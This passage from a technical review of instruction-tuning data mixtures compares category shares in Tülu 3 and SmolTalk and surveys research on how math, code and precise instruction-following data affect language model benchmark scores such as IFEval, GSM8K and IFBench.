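$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|T|}{|F|} \qquad\qquad \text{Balance} = -\sum_{t \in T} p(t) \log p(t)$$

Balance is the Shannon entropy, which is high when examples are spread evenly over many combinations. A dataset split evenly among four combinations scores 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one combination has 70% of the examples and the other three have 10% each, the score drops to 0.94. But the number of combinations also affects the score. A dataset with 55% of its examples in one combination and 5% in each of nine others scores 1.68, more than the even split among four. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of combinations would fix this. Coverage has a related weakness, since larger datasets tend to include more combinations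 just because of their size.

InsTag, an older tool, already had a coverage measure of this kind, the fraction of all known tags that appear in a dataset. Mo and colleagues also followed InsTag in comparing such measures with AlpacaEval scores.

They did this for eight public datasets and report that the measures correlate well with performance. WizardLM, Alpaca-GPT4 and Open Assistant have high values and good AlpacaEval scores, while FLAN and a chain-of-thought collection are low on both. Eight datasets are very few, however, and there are serious exceptions. Alpaca-GPT4, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions have similar coverage and balance but very different AlpacaEval scores. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the answers, which GPT-4 wrote for Alpaca-GPT4 and much weaker models wrote for the other two. Their taggers use only the instruction, so they cannot detect this difference.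 The same explanation could account for part of the correlation. AlpacaEval tests chat, so FLAN's older language tasks would probably prepare a model badly for it regardless of their coverage.

A second experiment in the paper is more convincing because it holds the pool and the amount of data fixed. Mo and colleagues selected 20% of a pool of 270,000 examples so as to cover as many combinations as possible. Llama 2 7B trained on this selection averaged 44.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 42.7 for a random 20%, 43.0 for a selection by InsTag and 43.8 for the whole pool. So coverage seems to help a little. Most of the gain over random selection came from two benchmarks, a set of Chinese exams and a multilingual question-answering test. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the selection scored a point lower than the random 20%. Raising the selection to 40% of the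 pool lowered the average to 43.7, which suggests that differences of half a point mean little.

Tagging errors also affect these measures. To save money, Mo and colleagues had GPT-4o label 49,000 instructions and trained smaller models to imitate it. The smaller models' labels matched GPT-4o's 93.1% of the time for thinking, 81.2% for subject and 80.9% for task. But coverage counts combinations of the three labels, and if the errors are independent, all three match only about 61% of the time. A wrong label can also create a combination that the dataset does not contain, which may make the dataset look more varied than it is.

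### Clusters and hand checks

Grouping examples by embedding does not require a list of classes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Software can then sort the examples into clusters, and the auditor reads a few from each cluster and names it. This step is the most likely to reveal a category that nobody thought to list. For instance, several thousand near-identical refusals would probably form a cluster even if the tagger had split them among ten classes.

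A trustworthy number is harder to get from embeddings. Mo and colleagues used Llama 2's internal representations to plot their selected examples on a two-dimensional map of the pool, and judged that their selection was spread more widely than InsTag's or a random one. They made the map with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbors together but distorts larger distances, so the apparent spread is weak evidence. Clusters may also reflect a text's style or language more than the skill it requires.

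The remaining method is to read the examples. Mo and colleagues had two people check 100 of GPT-4o's labels. On average, they accepted 97.5% of the thinking labels and 87.5% of the subject and task labels, and they agreed with each other on 85% of the tasks. A tagger can hardly do better than that where careful readers disagree.

A random sample of 100 examples is enough to catch a badly wrong tagger, but it is too small to measure small categories reliably. If 36% of the sample is math, the true share could easily be between 27% and 45%, and a category that makes up 3% of the mixture would contribute only about three examples. It is better to draw a separate sample from each source and each tag, and to check most closely where the source and tag conflict. For instance, reading 100 examples from Aya would quickly show whether they are really in English.

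### Four yardsticks

Suppose that everyone accepts the numbers. Is 58% of the tokens too much for math?

Equal shares are the simplest standard. Each of Tülu 3's six English categories would get 16.7% of the tokens, so math would lose more than two thirds of its share and precise instruction following would grow eightfold. But the result depends on how one defines the categories. If math were split into algebra and geometry, the two together would get 29%. The result also depends on the unit, since equal numbers of examples would leave safety with 6% of the tokens. Small categories also cannot grow this much without new data, and Li and colleagues had to repeat examples to fill them.

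A second approach is to match the mixture to what people ask for. Some of the best data come from a 2025 working paper on ChatGPT use, which drew on a representative sample of about 1.1 million conversations. According to Harvard, no researcher read any of the messages, so these categories also come from automatic tagging. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University (UNU), reports that programming accounts for only 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. A second UNU summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, lists practical guidance, information and writing as the main uses. About two thirds of the writing requests are for editing, translating, summarizing or other work on existing text.

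By this standard, Tülu 3 has three or four times too much code, too much role-play, and far too little editing, which makes up 1% of its examples. SmolTalk, with 11% editing, looks much closer to real use. But ChatGPT's users don't represent every model's users, and many programmers now work in separate coding tools. More basically, demand is a poor measure of how much training a skill needs. People often ask for help adapting a recipe, and a pretrained model probably needs few examples to do it well. Dangerous requests are rare, but a developer would want them to make up a larger share of training than of use.

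Test scores avoid that objection because they measure what the model can do. If a model is weak at something that matters, the mixture needs more examples of it, or better ones. But it is hard to decide which scores to trust, because two tests of the same skill can give different results. *Fixing It in Post* trained Llama 3.1 8B on Tülu 3 and on SmolTalk. The two models scored almost the same on GSM8K (74.4% for Tülu 3 and 74.8% for SmolTalk), which suggests that Tülu 3's extra math didn't help, but the Tülu 3 model did better on the harder MATH benchmark (12.3% to 10.4%). The mixtures differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the share of math.

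Li and colleagues provide a cleaner test because they reweighted Tülu 3 itself. They compared its original shares with equal tokens and equal examples per category, and the best division depended on the model and the kind of test. Averaged over six benchmarks, the original shares were best for Llama 3.1 8B, equal tokens for Llama 3.1 70B, and equal examples for Qwen2.5 32B. Measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better, the original shares beat both equal divisions on all three models. A larger share also did not reliably help the category that received it. Moving to equal tokens raised the share of precise instruction-following data from 2% to 17%. IFEval scores rose from 57.7% to 61.2% on Qwen, but they fell from 54.5% to 51.9% on the 8B Llama and from 65.3% to 46.7% on the 70B Llama, perhaps because those models saw the same examples repeatedly.

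By the fourth standard, a mixture is balanced if moving a small amount of training from one category to another would bring no overall gain. A category can then have a small share because the model learns it quickly, or a large one because the model keeps improving at it. This is the most sensible standard in principle, but the hardest to apply, because one must estimate the effect of data before training on it. For Llama 3.1 70B, Li and colleagues estimate that math should have 12.8% of the tokens, code 10.1%, precise instruction following 15.6% and safety 25.3%. They define the gain as lower perplexity, so the large share for safety means that the model could still get much better at predicting safety answers, but does not show that users need a model that refuses more.

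These standards give different answers for code, which has 13% of the tokens. Equal shares would raise it to 17%, Li and colleagues' estimate would cut it to 10%, and matching ChatGPT's usage would put it nearer 4%. A developer who goes by coding scores would probably add more, since Nvidia found that the scores kept rising as it added data. Equal shares and Li and colleagues' estimate of marginal benefit both imply that math has too much and precise instruction following too little. But these two standards are not independent. Li and colleagues add up the perplexities of the six categories with equal weight, so their estimate also depends on the choice of categories.

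## Does a large share of math and code help or harm other abilities?

In a broad mixture, a large amount of math data raises math scores and has little effect on other abilities. Llama 3.1 8B trained on Tülu 3 without the math data does much worse on math tests and about as well on everything else. Training on math alone is riskier. In one experiment it cut a model's IFEval score from 66% to 22%, though a similar experiment found a small gain. The result depends on the base model, the form of the solutions and the length of training. There is less evidence on code, but two recent experiments suggest code data helps with math.

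### Training without the math data

Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the full Tülu 3 mixture, then repeated the training without the math datasets and again without WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

| Test | Full mixture | Without math | Without WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 64.1 | 75.8 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
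| IFEval | 72.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.9 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 61.3 | 60.9 | 59.3 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| Average | 60.1 | 58.2 | 58.9 |

Without math, GSM8K falls by 12 points and MATH by 8. The other ten scores fall by 0.2 points on average.

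The run without math is shorter, but the model still sees each remaining example twice, as in the run with math. The other categories therefore keep the same amount of data while their shares grow by about 55%, and their scores hardly change. This suggests that the amount of data in a category matters more than its share in a mixture of this size. It is also possible that removing math helped the other categories while the shorter run hurt them, and the two effects canceled out.

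Tülu 3 may even contain more math than it needs. In another run, the team removed the examples it had generated from imaginary personas, which include two thirds of the math data. Math's share dropped from 36% to about 17%, yet GSM8K rose slightly to 76.8 and MATH fell only to 30.1. (The main damage in that run was to instruction following.)

The WildChat conversations have a broader effect than the math data. They make up only 11% of the prompts, but removing them lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score by two fifths and most other scores slightly.

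Runs that differ only in their random seed, which affects such things as the order of the examples, show how much of this could be chance. Five such runs of the 8B model on the full mixture had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drops to 58.2 and 58.9 are well outside the usual variation. Three runs of the 70B model averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. That spread is larger than the effect of removing math from the 8B model's training data, so a single removal run at 70B could easily mislead.

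Single scores probably vary more than averages do. The IFEval score fell by 2.2 points without math, 2.7 without WildChat and 1.8 without the safety data. These losses are so similar that removing math probably didn't cause the first one. Perhaps the full run scored high on IFEval by chance, or perhaps any shorter run lowers the score by a couple of points.

Lambert and colleagues also trained on smaller samples of the mixture, with the categories in the same proportions. GSM8K scores kept rising up to the full amount of data, while TruthfulQA scores fell as the data grew. They did not report a run without the code data, so the effect of Tülu 3's code on other abilities remains unmeasured.

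### Tülu 3 against SmolTalk

Comparing two whole mixtures is a weaker test because they differ in many ways at once, but *Fixing It in Post* uses the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same training settings for both. The two models are level on GSM8K, even though Tülu 3 has the larger share of math.

The Tülu 3 model scores 58.5% on HumanEval and the SmolTalk model 54.5%, a difference of about seven problems. When the team trained on samples of 100,000 examples from each mixture, SmolTalk was ahead, 52.4% to 50.6%. Adding 3,000 examples to a selection of 80,000 also raised GSM8K by 2.8 points and HumanEval by 2.5, which looks more like noise than an effect of the extra data. So the Tülu 3 model's higher HumanEval score is weak evidence that its code data is better.

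The gaps are larger on TruthfulQA, where SmolTalk leads Tülu 3 by 55.7% to 46.4%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, where it leads by 45.5% to 39.1%. The base model scored 45.2% and 46.5% on these tests, so training on Tülu 3 barely changed the TruthfulQA score and lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score.

The extra math is unlikely to be the main cause, because removing all the math from Tülu 3 raised TruthfulQA by only 0.3 points and BIG-Bench Hard by 1.0. Most of the difference must come from something else about the two mixtures, such as who wrote the answers or how many turns the conversations have. The gap on TruthfulQA also nearly disappears on the small SmolLM2 1.7B model, where the scores are 44.7% and 44.0%.

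Scores also depend on how the test is given. Lambert and colleagues had their model reason step by step on BIG-Bench Hard and got 67.9%, while *Fixing It in Post* reports 39.1% for a model trained on the same data. That paper's main results table also has an error. The rows for GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, are identical in every column, so neither can be used to compare the mixtures.

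### When data is scarce and when it is plentiful

The idea that categories help one another when data is scarce and compete when it is plentiful comes largely from Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*. They fine-tuned the first LLaMA models, which are very weak by current standards, on three datasets (math, code and chat), both separately and combined. They did this with all of the data and with 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 of it.

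Combining the datasets generally helped when only 1/256 of each was used, but generally hurt when all the data was used. For the 7B model, the effect turned from helpful to harmful somewhere between 1/64 and 1/16. The table gives the scores for the full datasets. MT-Bench is a chat test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of 10.

| Test | Training data | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Math only | 49.1 | 51.4 | 57.9 |
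| GSM8K | All three | 47.5 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval | Code only | 18.4 | 17.1 | 26.8 |
| HumanEval | All three | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| MT-Bench | Chat only | 5.88 | 6.13 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench | All three | 5.76 | 5.73 | 6.07 |

The combined run has as much math as the math-only run, plus the other data, so a shortage of math examples can't explain its lower math score. The loss is small, between 0.5 and 1.6 points. Results on code were inconsistent, with the 13B model solving four more problems and the 33B model solving 13 fewer.

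Dong and colleagues suggest that once a category has enough data, examples from other categories act as noise. They found that some of the conflict came from the chat data, which contained code and math in a different style from the dedicated code and math datasets. Removing those conversations shrank the chat dataset from 86,000 examples to 63,000 and eased the conflict. So some of the apparent conflict between chat and code may come from mixing two styles of code.

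They also conclude that the amount of each kind of data matters, rather than the ratio between them. They held the chat data fixed and added different amounts of math and code, from 1/256 of the available data to all of it. MT-Bench scores showed no clear trend, even with only about 1,500 chat examples. In the table above, however, adding all the math and code lowered the 33B model's MT-Bench score by more than half a point. And because the ratio changed only when the amount of math and code did, the experiment can't fully separate the effects of ratio and amount.

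Training these old models on one category did little to improve their abilities in the others. The 7B model trained only on math scored 2.53 on MT-Bench. The one trained only on code scored 4.5% on GSM8K, while the one trained only on chat scored 11.1%.

Training order had larger effects than mixing did. The 7B model scored 6.02 on MT-Bench when it learned math and code first and chat afterward, slightly better than when all the data was mixed, but its GSM8K score was 32.6% instead of 47.5%. Adding 1/256 of the math and code data to the chat stage raised GSM8K to 41.9% without hurting chat. A very small amount of data can apparently preserve much of a skill the model has already learned.

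### Training only on math

Several recent experiments train models only on math. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with SFT on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and another with reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for each correct final answer. Both methods greatly improved the model's math. SFT made it worse at following instructions, answering questions about a conversation and spotting false claims, while reinforcement learning improved all three.

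They measure transfer with an index. For a group of tests $g$, such as coding and science or everyday language tasks, they first calculate the average relative gain over the base model:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{trained}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}} \qquad\qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

Here $B_g$ is the set of tests in the group and $R_b$ is the score on test $b$. The index is positive if the gains in math come with gains elsewhere. On tasks that need little reasoning, it was +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for SFT on solutions with reasoning traces.

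The index can mislead because it divides by the gain in math. A third model, trained on solutions without traces, had an index of −250, mainly because it gained little in math. It lost less than the model trained with traces, about 45% on average compared with 65%.

More than a year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same problems on the same model and on Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SFT half of the experiment with 20,480 other math problems, then extended the training. The table gives scores for Qwen3-14B-Base. The three teams measured the untrained model differently, so rows are comparable only within the same study. In HaluEval, the model judges whether an answer contains invented facts.

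| Study | Training | MATH (500 problems) | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | None | 60.4 | 29.7 | 69.2 | 35.7 |
| | SFT with traces | 85.0 | 21.9 | 42.3 | 2.3 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 40.6 | 70.0 | 40.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | None | 75.5 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 35.8 |
| | SFT with traces | 87.7 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 87.4 | 35.3 | 59.6 | 29.1 |
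| Ren and colleagues | None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 54.7 |
| | SFT with traces, one pass | 90.5 | 42.2 | 54.3 | 76.0 |
| | SFT with traces, eight passes | 95.1 | 55.1 | 68.9 | 72.8 |

In all three studies, a short run of math SFT lowered IFEval scores by 10 to 44 points. Nearly all their other results conflict. LiveCodeBench scores fell in two studies and rose in the third. Reinforcement learning did not lower IFEval scores in the first study but lowered them by 6.6 points in the second, although both used the same model and problems.

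The effect of math training depends heavily on the base model. After math SFT, Qwen improved on 4 of the 14 tests outside math, while Gemma got worse on all 14. Even Gemma's score on the 500 MATH problems fell, from 80.9% to 80.3%. Reinforcement learning moved the two models in opposite directions on several tests. On a tool-use test, for example, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

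Cheng and colleagues think that SFT harmed Gemma more than Qwen because the solutions came from a Qwen model, whose reasoning is closer to that of the Qwen model being trained. That is plausible, but the Gemma model also had more ability to lose, because it had already been instruction-tuned, while the Qwen model was a base model. On a test of questions about conversations, Gemma started at 52.3% and Qwen at 11.8%, and SFT reduced both to 1.6%.

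### Longer training and better solutions

Ren and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments stopped too soon. As they trained Qwen3-14B-Base, scores for code, science and instruction following first fell, then recovered, and ended above their starting points. At a lower learning rate, where each step changes the model less, the IFEval score was down to 40.5% after one pass through the data, so an experiment that ended there would have shown severe damage.

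Repeated training on a small set of problems worked better than a single pass through a larger set. A model trained for eight passes through about 2,500 problems scored 63.4% on IFEval and 61.7% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition. A model trained for one pass through 20,480 problems, with the same number of training steps of the same size, scored 59.8% on IFEval and 48.0% on the AIME.

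Not every model recovers fully. InternLM2.5-20B still scored 46.9% on IFEval after eight passes, compared with 51.1% before training. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, gained little or got worse on every test, including math.

They also varied the solutions. Each row below comes from training on about 20,000 examples for the same number of passes, so the share of math and the number of examples stay fixed, but the number of tokens varies because traces are long.

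| What Qwen3-14B-Base trained on | MATH (500 problems) | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Model-written solutions with traces | 95.1 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without traces | 82.4 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 74.8 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Traces for an arithmetic game | 91.5 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions are often terse and skip steps. Training on them nearly halved the coding score and even made the model worse at math. Training on model-written solutions to the same problems improved all three scores, with or without traces. Math-only training can therefore broadly improve or broadly damage a model, and the share of math alone doesn't predict which.

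Long traces have a cost that these three tests don't measure: they made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Does code improve general reasoning?

Dong and colleagues (2023) found that their code-only model was worse at math than their chat-only model. This doesn't support the common claim that code teaches a model to reason, but their code data had short answers and no reasoning traces.

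The result is very different with traces. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 coding problems instead of math problems. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% after math training. On LiveCodeBench, the code-trained model scored 66.9% and the math-trained model 55.1%. Each kind of data was better for its own subject, but training on code produced most of the math gain that training on math did. Different models wrote the two sets of traces, so the subject wasn't the only difference between them.

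Cheng and colleagues found something similar with reinforcement learning. They added 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 math problems and kept the number and size of the training steps the same, so the model practiced slightly less math. It scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.1% without the code. AIME has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but adding code did not hurt the model's math. Its score on a planning test also rose, from 66.1% to 72.1%. Instruction following and tool use got a little worse, with IFEval falling from 59.6% to 56.7% and the tool-use test from 22.7% to 20.6%.

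These results concern code used alone or with math, so they don't show that a general mixture would improve if its share of code rose from 15% to 30%.

### Shared skills

One explanation for positive transfer is that different tasks use the same skills. The arithmetic game in the table above is good evidence for this. The player combines a few given numbers to reach a target, which takes no advanced math or programming. Yet training on traces from this game raised the coding score by 6 points and the math score by nearly 14. The traces contain a lot of trial and error, checking and backtracking, and Ren and colleagues think the transfer comes from these habits. The weaker InternLM model gained less than a point in math from the same game, so a model seems to need enough knowledge to use these habits.

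Whether two tasks pull a model in the same direction can also be measured. Suppose that $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the losses on math and on some other task. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on math, the loss on the other task changes by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The gradients $\nabla L_A$ and $\nabla L_B$ describe how each task's loss changes with the model's weights. Training on math also improves the other task if the gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and harms it if they point in opposite directions.

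*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports layer-by-layer measurements of this kind for three models trained on math. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gradients mostly agreed, and training on math could improve other tasks. In two Qwen models, the agreement was weaker and sometimes negative, and ordinary SFT made them worse at other tasks. Lambert and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B in their removal experiment, which may be one reason why Tülu 3's large math share did so little harm. A mixture with the same shares could behave differently on a Qwen model.

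### Drift away from the base model

A second explanation is that SFT changes the model too much. It pushes the model toward answers from another source, whereas reinforcement learning mostly makes some of the model's own answers more likely. Huan and colleagues compared their models before and after training and found that SFT generally changed internal representations and next-token probabilities more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the probabilities of logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also changed those of many words unrelated to the problem.

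The paper's own figures show that drift can't be the whole explanation. On tasks that need little reasoning, representations shifted by almost the same amount on average after SFT with traces (38.2) as after reinforcement learning (36.9). But the SFT model's average score on those tasks fell from 45.7% to 21.1%, while the reinforcement learning model's rose to 53.2%.

Cheng and colleagues offer a more specific theory. They treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. For a new problem $x'$, their mathematical model predicts that SFT leaves only the strategies $z$ that maximize

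$$\sum_i c(x', x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[z = z_i]$$

where $c(x', x_i)$ measures how similar the new problem looks to training problem $x_i$, and $z_i$ is the strategy in that problem's solution. If those strategies suit the new problem, the model always picks a suitable one, and if none does, it never does. Reinforcement learning instead counts every strategy that would have solved $x_i$, so more of them survive and the model keeps its original preferences among them. The theory fits the finding that SFT does more damage when the solutions come from a very different model. The direct evidence covers only reinforcement learning, though. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in the model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

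If drift causes the harm, a lower learning rate should reduce it. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports this for specialized training, where a lower rate greatly reduced the losses on general tasks and kept most of the gain on the target task. Ren and colleagues found the opposite, with IFEval at 54.3% after one pass at the higher rate and 40.5% at the lower one. But they were teaching a base model to write long traces, which takes a lot of training, so the lower rate may have left the model at the bottom of the dip. A lower rate is probably safer for lightly adjusting a finished assistant than for teaching a new way of answering.

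### Habits of style and length

The simplest explanation is that the model learns the form of its training answers and uses it everywhere. Several of the worst scores above fit this explanation. HaluEval is a yes-or-no test, so guessing would get about half the answers right. Scores of 2.3% and 0.0% are hard to explain by lost knowledge, and suggest that the model stopped giving answers the grading program could recognize. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, however, math training raised the HaluEval score.

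Limits on answer length may explain other zero scores. Cheng and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens but limited answers to 4,096 tokens on some tests, including a science test where both models fell to 0.0% after SFT. A model that has learned to write long reasoning would often reach the limit before it answered.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong afterward, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Models trained narrowly on code reasoning forgot a lot by this measure. When the team read the answers, they found that some models gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option, or put the answer inside a Python program. Models trained on a broader mixture of reasoning data forgot less, but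 these were finished models with different histories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth.

During the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues found, answers became much longer early in training, when scores were lowest, and shorter as scores recovered. Small models kept writing long answers and recovered less. Perhaps a model copies the look of a long solution before it learns how to use one.

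When a model follows instructions less reliably after math training, users are affected whether it has lost the ability or only the habit. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test whose prompts each combine a math problem with a constraint, such as using only lowercase letters. Math training raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6% to 65.0% but cut the score for meeting the constraints from 50.1% to 21.3%.

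If habits cause much of the damage, rewriting the training answers in the model's own style should reduce it. *RAFT* (2026) tries this as part of a method for specialized training. Compared with ordinary SFT, the method raised IFEval scores by 10.2% in relative terms, along with scores in the target subjects. But it also adds a second stage in which the original model guides the new one, so the gain can't be credited to style alone.

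The habit explanation would also account for the difference between Tülu 3 and the math-only experiments. Tülu 3 includes hundreds of thousands of conversations, refusals and short factual answers alongside the math, so a model trained on it would not learn to treat every request as a math problem. If so, adding a few thousand ordinary conversations to a math-only run should remove much of the harm. The 2023 experiment is consistent with this, though it tested the reverse case: mixing a little of the earlier math data into a chat stage kept that stage from erasing the model's GSM8K performance.

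## What happens when precise instruction following is thinly covered?

About 30,000 precise instruction-following examples, 3.2% of the Tülu 3 mixture, probably account for most of a 19-point gain on IFEval, the standard test. Removing them made no difference on a test with other constraints, so the model seems to have learned IFEval's constraints more than a general skill. Training on long math solutions can also make models worse at following constraints, but it doesn't have to, since reasoning models have some of the best scores on unfamiliar constraints.

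### From 33 instructions to 29,980 examples

Lambert and colleagues took their constraints from IFEval itself. Their 33 handwritten instructions include one or two for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types. As with the math problems, they gave GPT-4o an imaginary person, or persona, from a pool of about 250,000. This time they also included one of the 33 instructions as an example and asked for a new instruction with the same type of constraint. GPT-4o also wrote the answers.

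Suppose the persona is a machine learning researcher and the sample asks for exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4o might write: "Explain to a new colleague why neural networks overfit. Your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs." A few lines of Python can check the answer:

```python
def has_three_paragraphs(answer):
    paragraphs = [p for p in answer.split("\n\n") if p.strip()]
    return len(paragraphs) == 3
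```

A function that checks only for three paragraphs accepts three paragraphs about tulips, whatever the question was. It rejects an excellent three-paragraph explanation with a title above it, because the title counts as a fourth paragraph. IFEval's loose scoring, which Lambert and colleagues use, would accept the titled explanation because it also checks the answer with its first line removed.

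Examples with more constraints are harder to make this way, because the model that writes the answers has to meet the constraints itself. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave five open models prompts with up to five constraints each. The best model, Qwen-72B, met every constraint in only 26% of its answers. Across all five models, 54% of the fully correct answers were to prompts with a single constraint, and only 2% to prompts with five. A developer who keeps only the answers that pass the check will therefore end up with mostly easy examples.

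### A small share with a large effect

In the Tülu 3 removal experiments, one run left out all the data made with personas. The table compares it with the other runs. The last column shows scores on IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), a test of 52 constraints that are not in IFEval. The team did not look at these scores during development.

| Data removed | Examples removed | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
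|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| All persona data | 284,919 | 53.6 | 18.0 |
| Math | 334,252 | 70.6 | 18.3 |
| Safety | 110,983 | 71.0 | 17.6 |
| WildChat | 100,000 | 70.1 | 20.8 |

Without the persona data, the model fails about 104 more of IFEval's 541 prompts. But removing that data also removed about 220,000 math examples and 35,000 Python exercises. Only about a tenth of the removed data was for instruction following.

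IFEval fell by only 2.2 points in the math run, which left out all the persona math and another 114,000 math examples. That change is close to the standard error of a single score on 541 prompts, about 2 points. No run left out only the Python exercises, but it is hard to see how they could explain the other 17 points. Most of the drop almost certainly comes from removing the 29,980 instruction-following examples.

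For comparison, the 334,000 math examples add 12 points on GSM8K and 8 on MATH. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but a category's share doesn't reliably show how much it matters. IFEval tests a narrow set of constraints and the training data cover all of them, so the model may not need many examples of each.

Without this data, the model still passes more than half of IFEval. A similar Llama model trained on Tülu 2, an earlier mixture from the same team, scores 42.3%. So models also learn a good deal about following constraints from ordinary instruction data.

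A larger share of instruction-following data doesn't necessarily help more. When Li and colleagues gave every category the same number of tokens, they had to repeat the scarce instruction-following examples, and IFEval scores fell on two of their three models.

### Does the skill carry over to new constraints?

Removing the persona data barely changed the IFEval-OOD score, which went from 17.6% to 18.0% (last column of the table). This suggests that the persona data doesn't help on IFEval-OOD. Lambert and colleagues conclude that their choice of data for precise instruction following made the model overfit to IFEval.

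The usual protection against overfitting would not have prevented this. The team searched its training prompts for text that also appeared in its tests and removed the matches. But a new request for exactly three paragraphs still trains the model on one of the test's 25 constraints, even though it shares little text with the test prompts.

Pyatkin and colleagues, who include several of the Tülu 3 team, developed the idea into IFBench, which has 58 constraints and 300 prompts. Most prompts combine a constraint with a real user's request from an unreleased part of WildChat, and people checked that the two were compatible. The constraints involve counting, formatting, copying text, and choosing words or arranging sentences in unusual ways. For example, one requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires an emoji at the end of every sentence.

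The table shows the gap between scores on the two tests in 2025. The Tülu 3 scores come from the paper, and the others come from a leaderboard by Ai2, the Allen Institute.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after all stages | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1 | 38.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 95.0 | 69.3 |

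IFEval and IFBench rank the models in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 26 points below Claude 4 Sonnet on IFEval but 10 points above it on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but the new constraints are also harder. The researchers chose some for their difficulty, and many people would struggle to alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. After preference tuning, Tülu 3 met only 7% of the constraints on word choice. The same model met 35% of the new format constraints, compared with 94% of IFEval's. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for this difference, since several of the new format constraints are as simple as the one about emoji. Novelty and difficulty probably both contribute to the lower scores.

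One of their experiments better isolates the effect of novelty. They used reinforcement learning to train models on IFEval's own constraint types, but with different numbers. For example, the maximum length might be between 20 and 40 sentences in training but between 1 and 20 in the test. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did as well as those trained on the test's range alone, and often better. So even changing the numbers can hurt performance, and varying them more widely in training is an easy remedy.

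In another experiment, they left out one group of constraints at a time. Leaving out the constraints on letter case or format barely changed IFEval scores, but leaving out those on length or keywords lowered scores more. This looks like partial transfer between types. However, the starting model was Tülu 3, which had already been trained on all 25 types during SFT, so no group was new to it.

### More types of constraint

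If a model has trained on too few types of constraint, the obvious solution is to add more. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 new types for training and combined them with IFEval's 25. Reinforcement learning on this set raised Tülu 3's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Its score on the word-choice constraints rose from 7% to 48%, so those constraints were not simply beyond the model's abilities.

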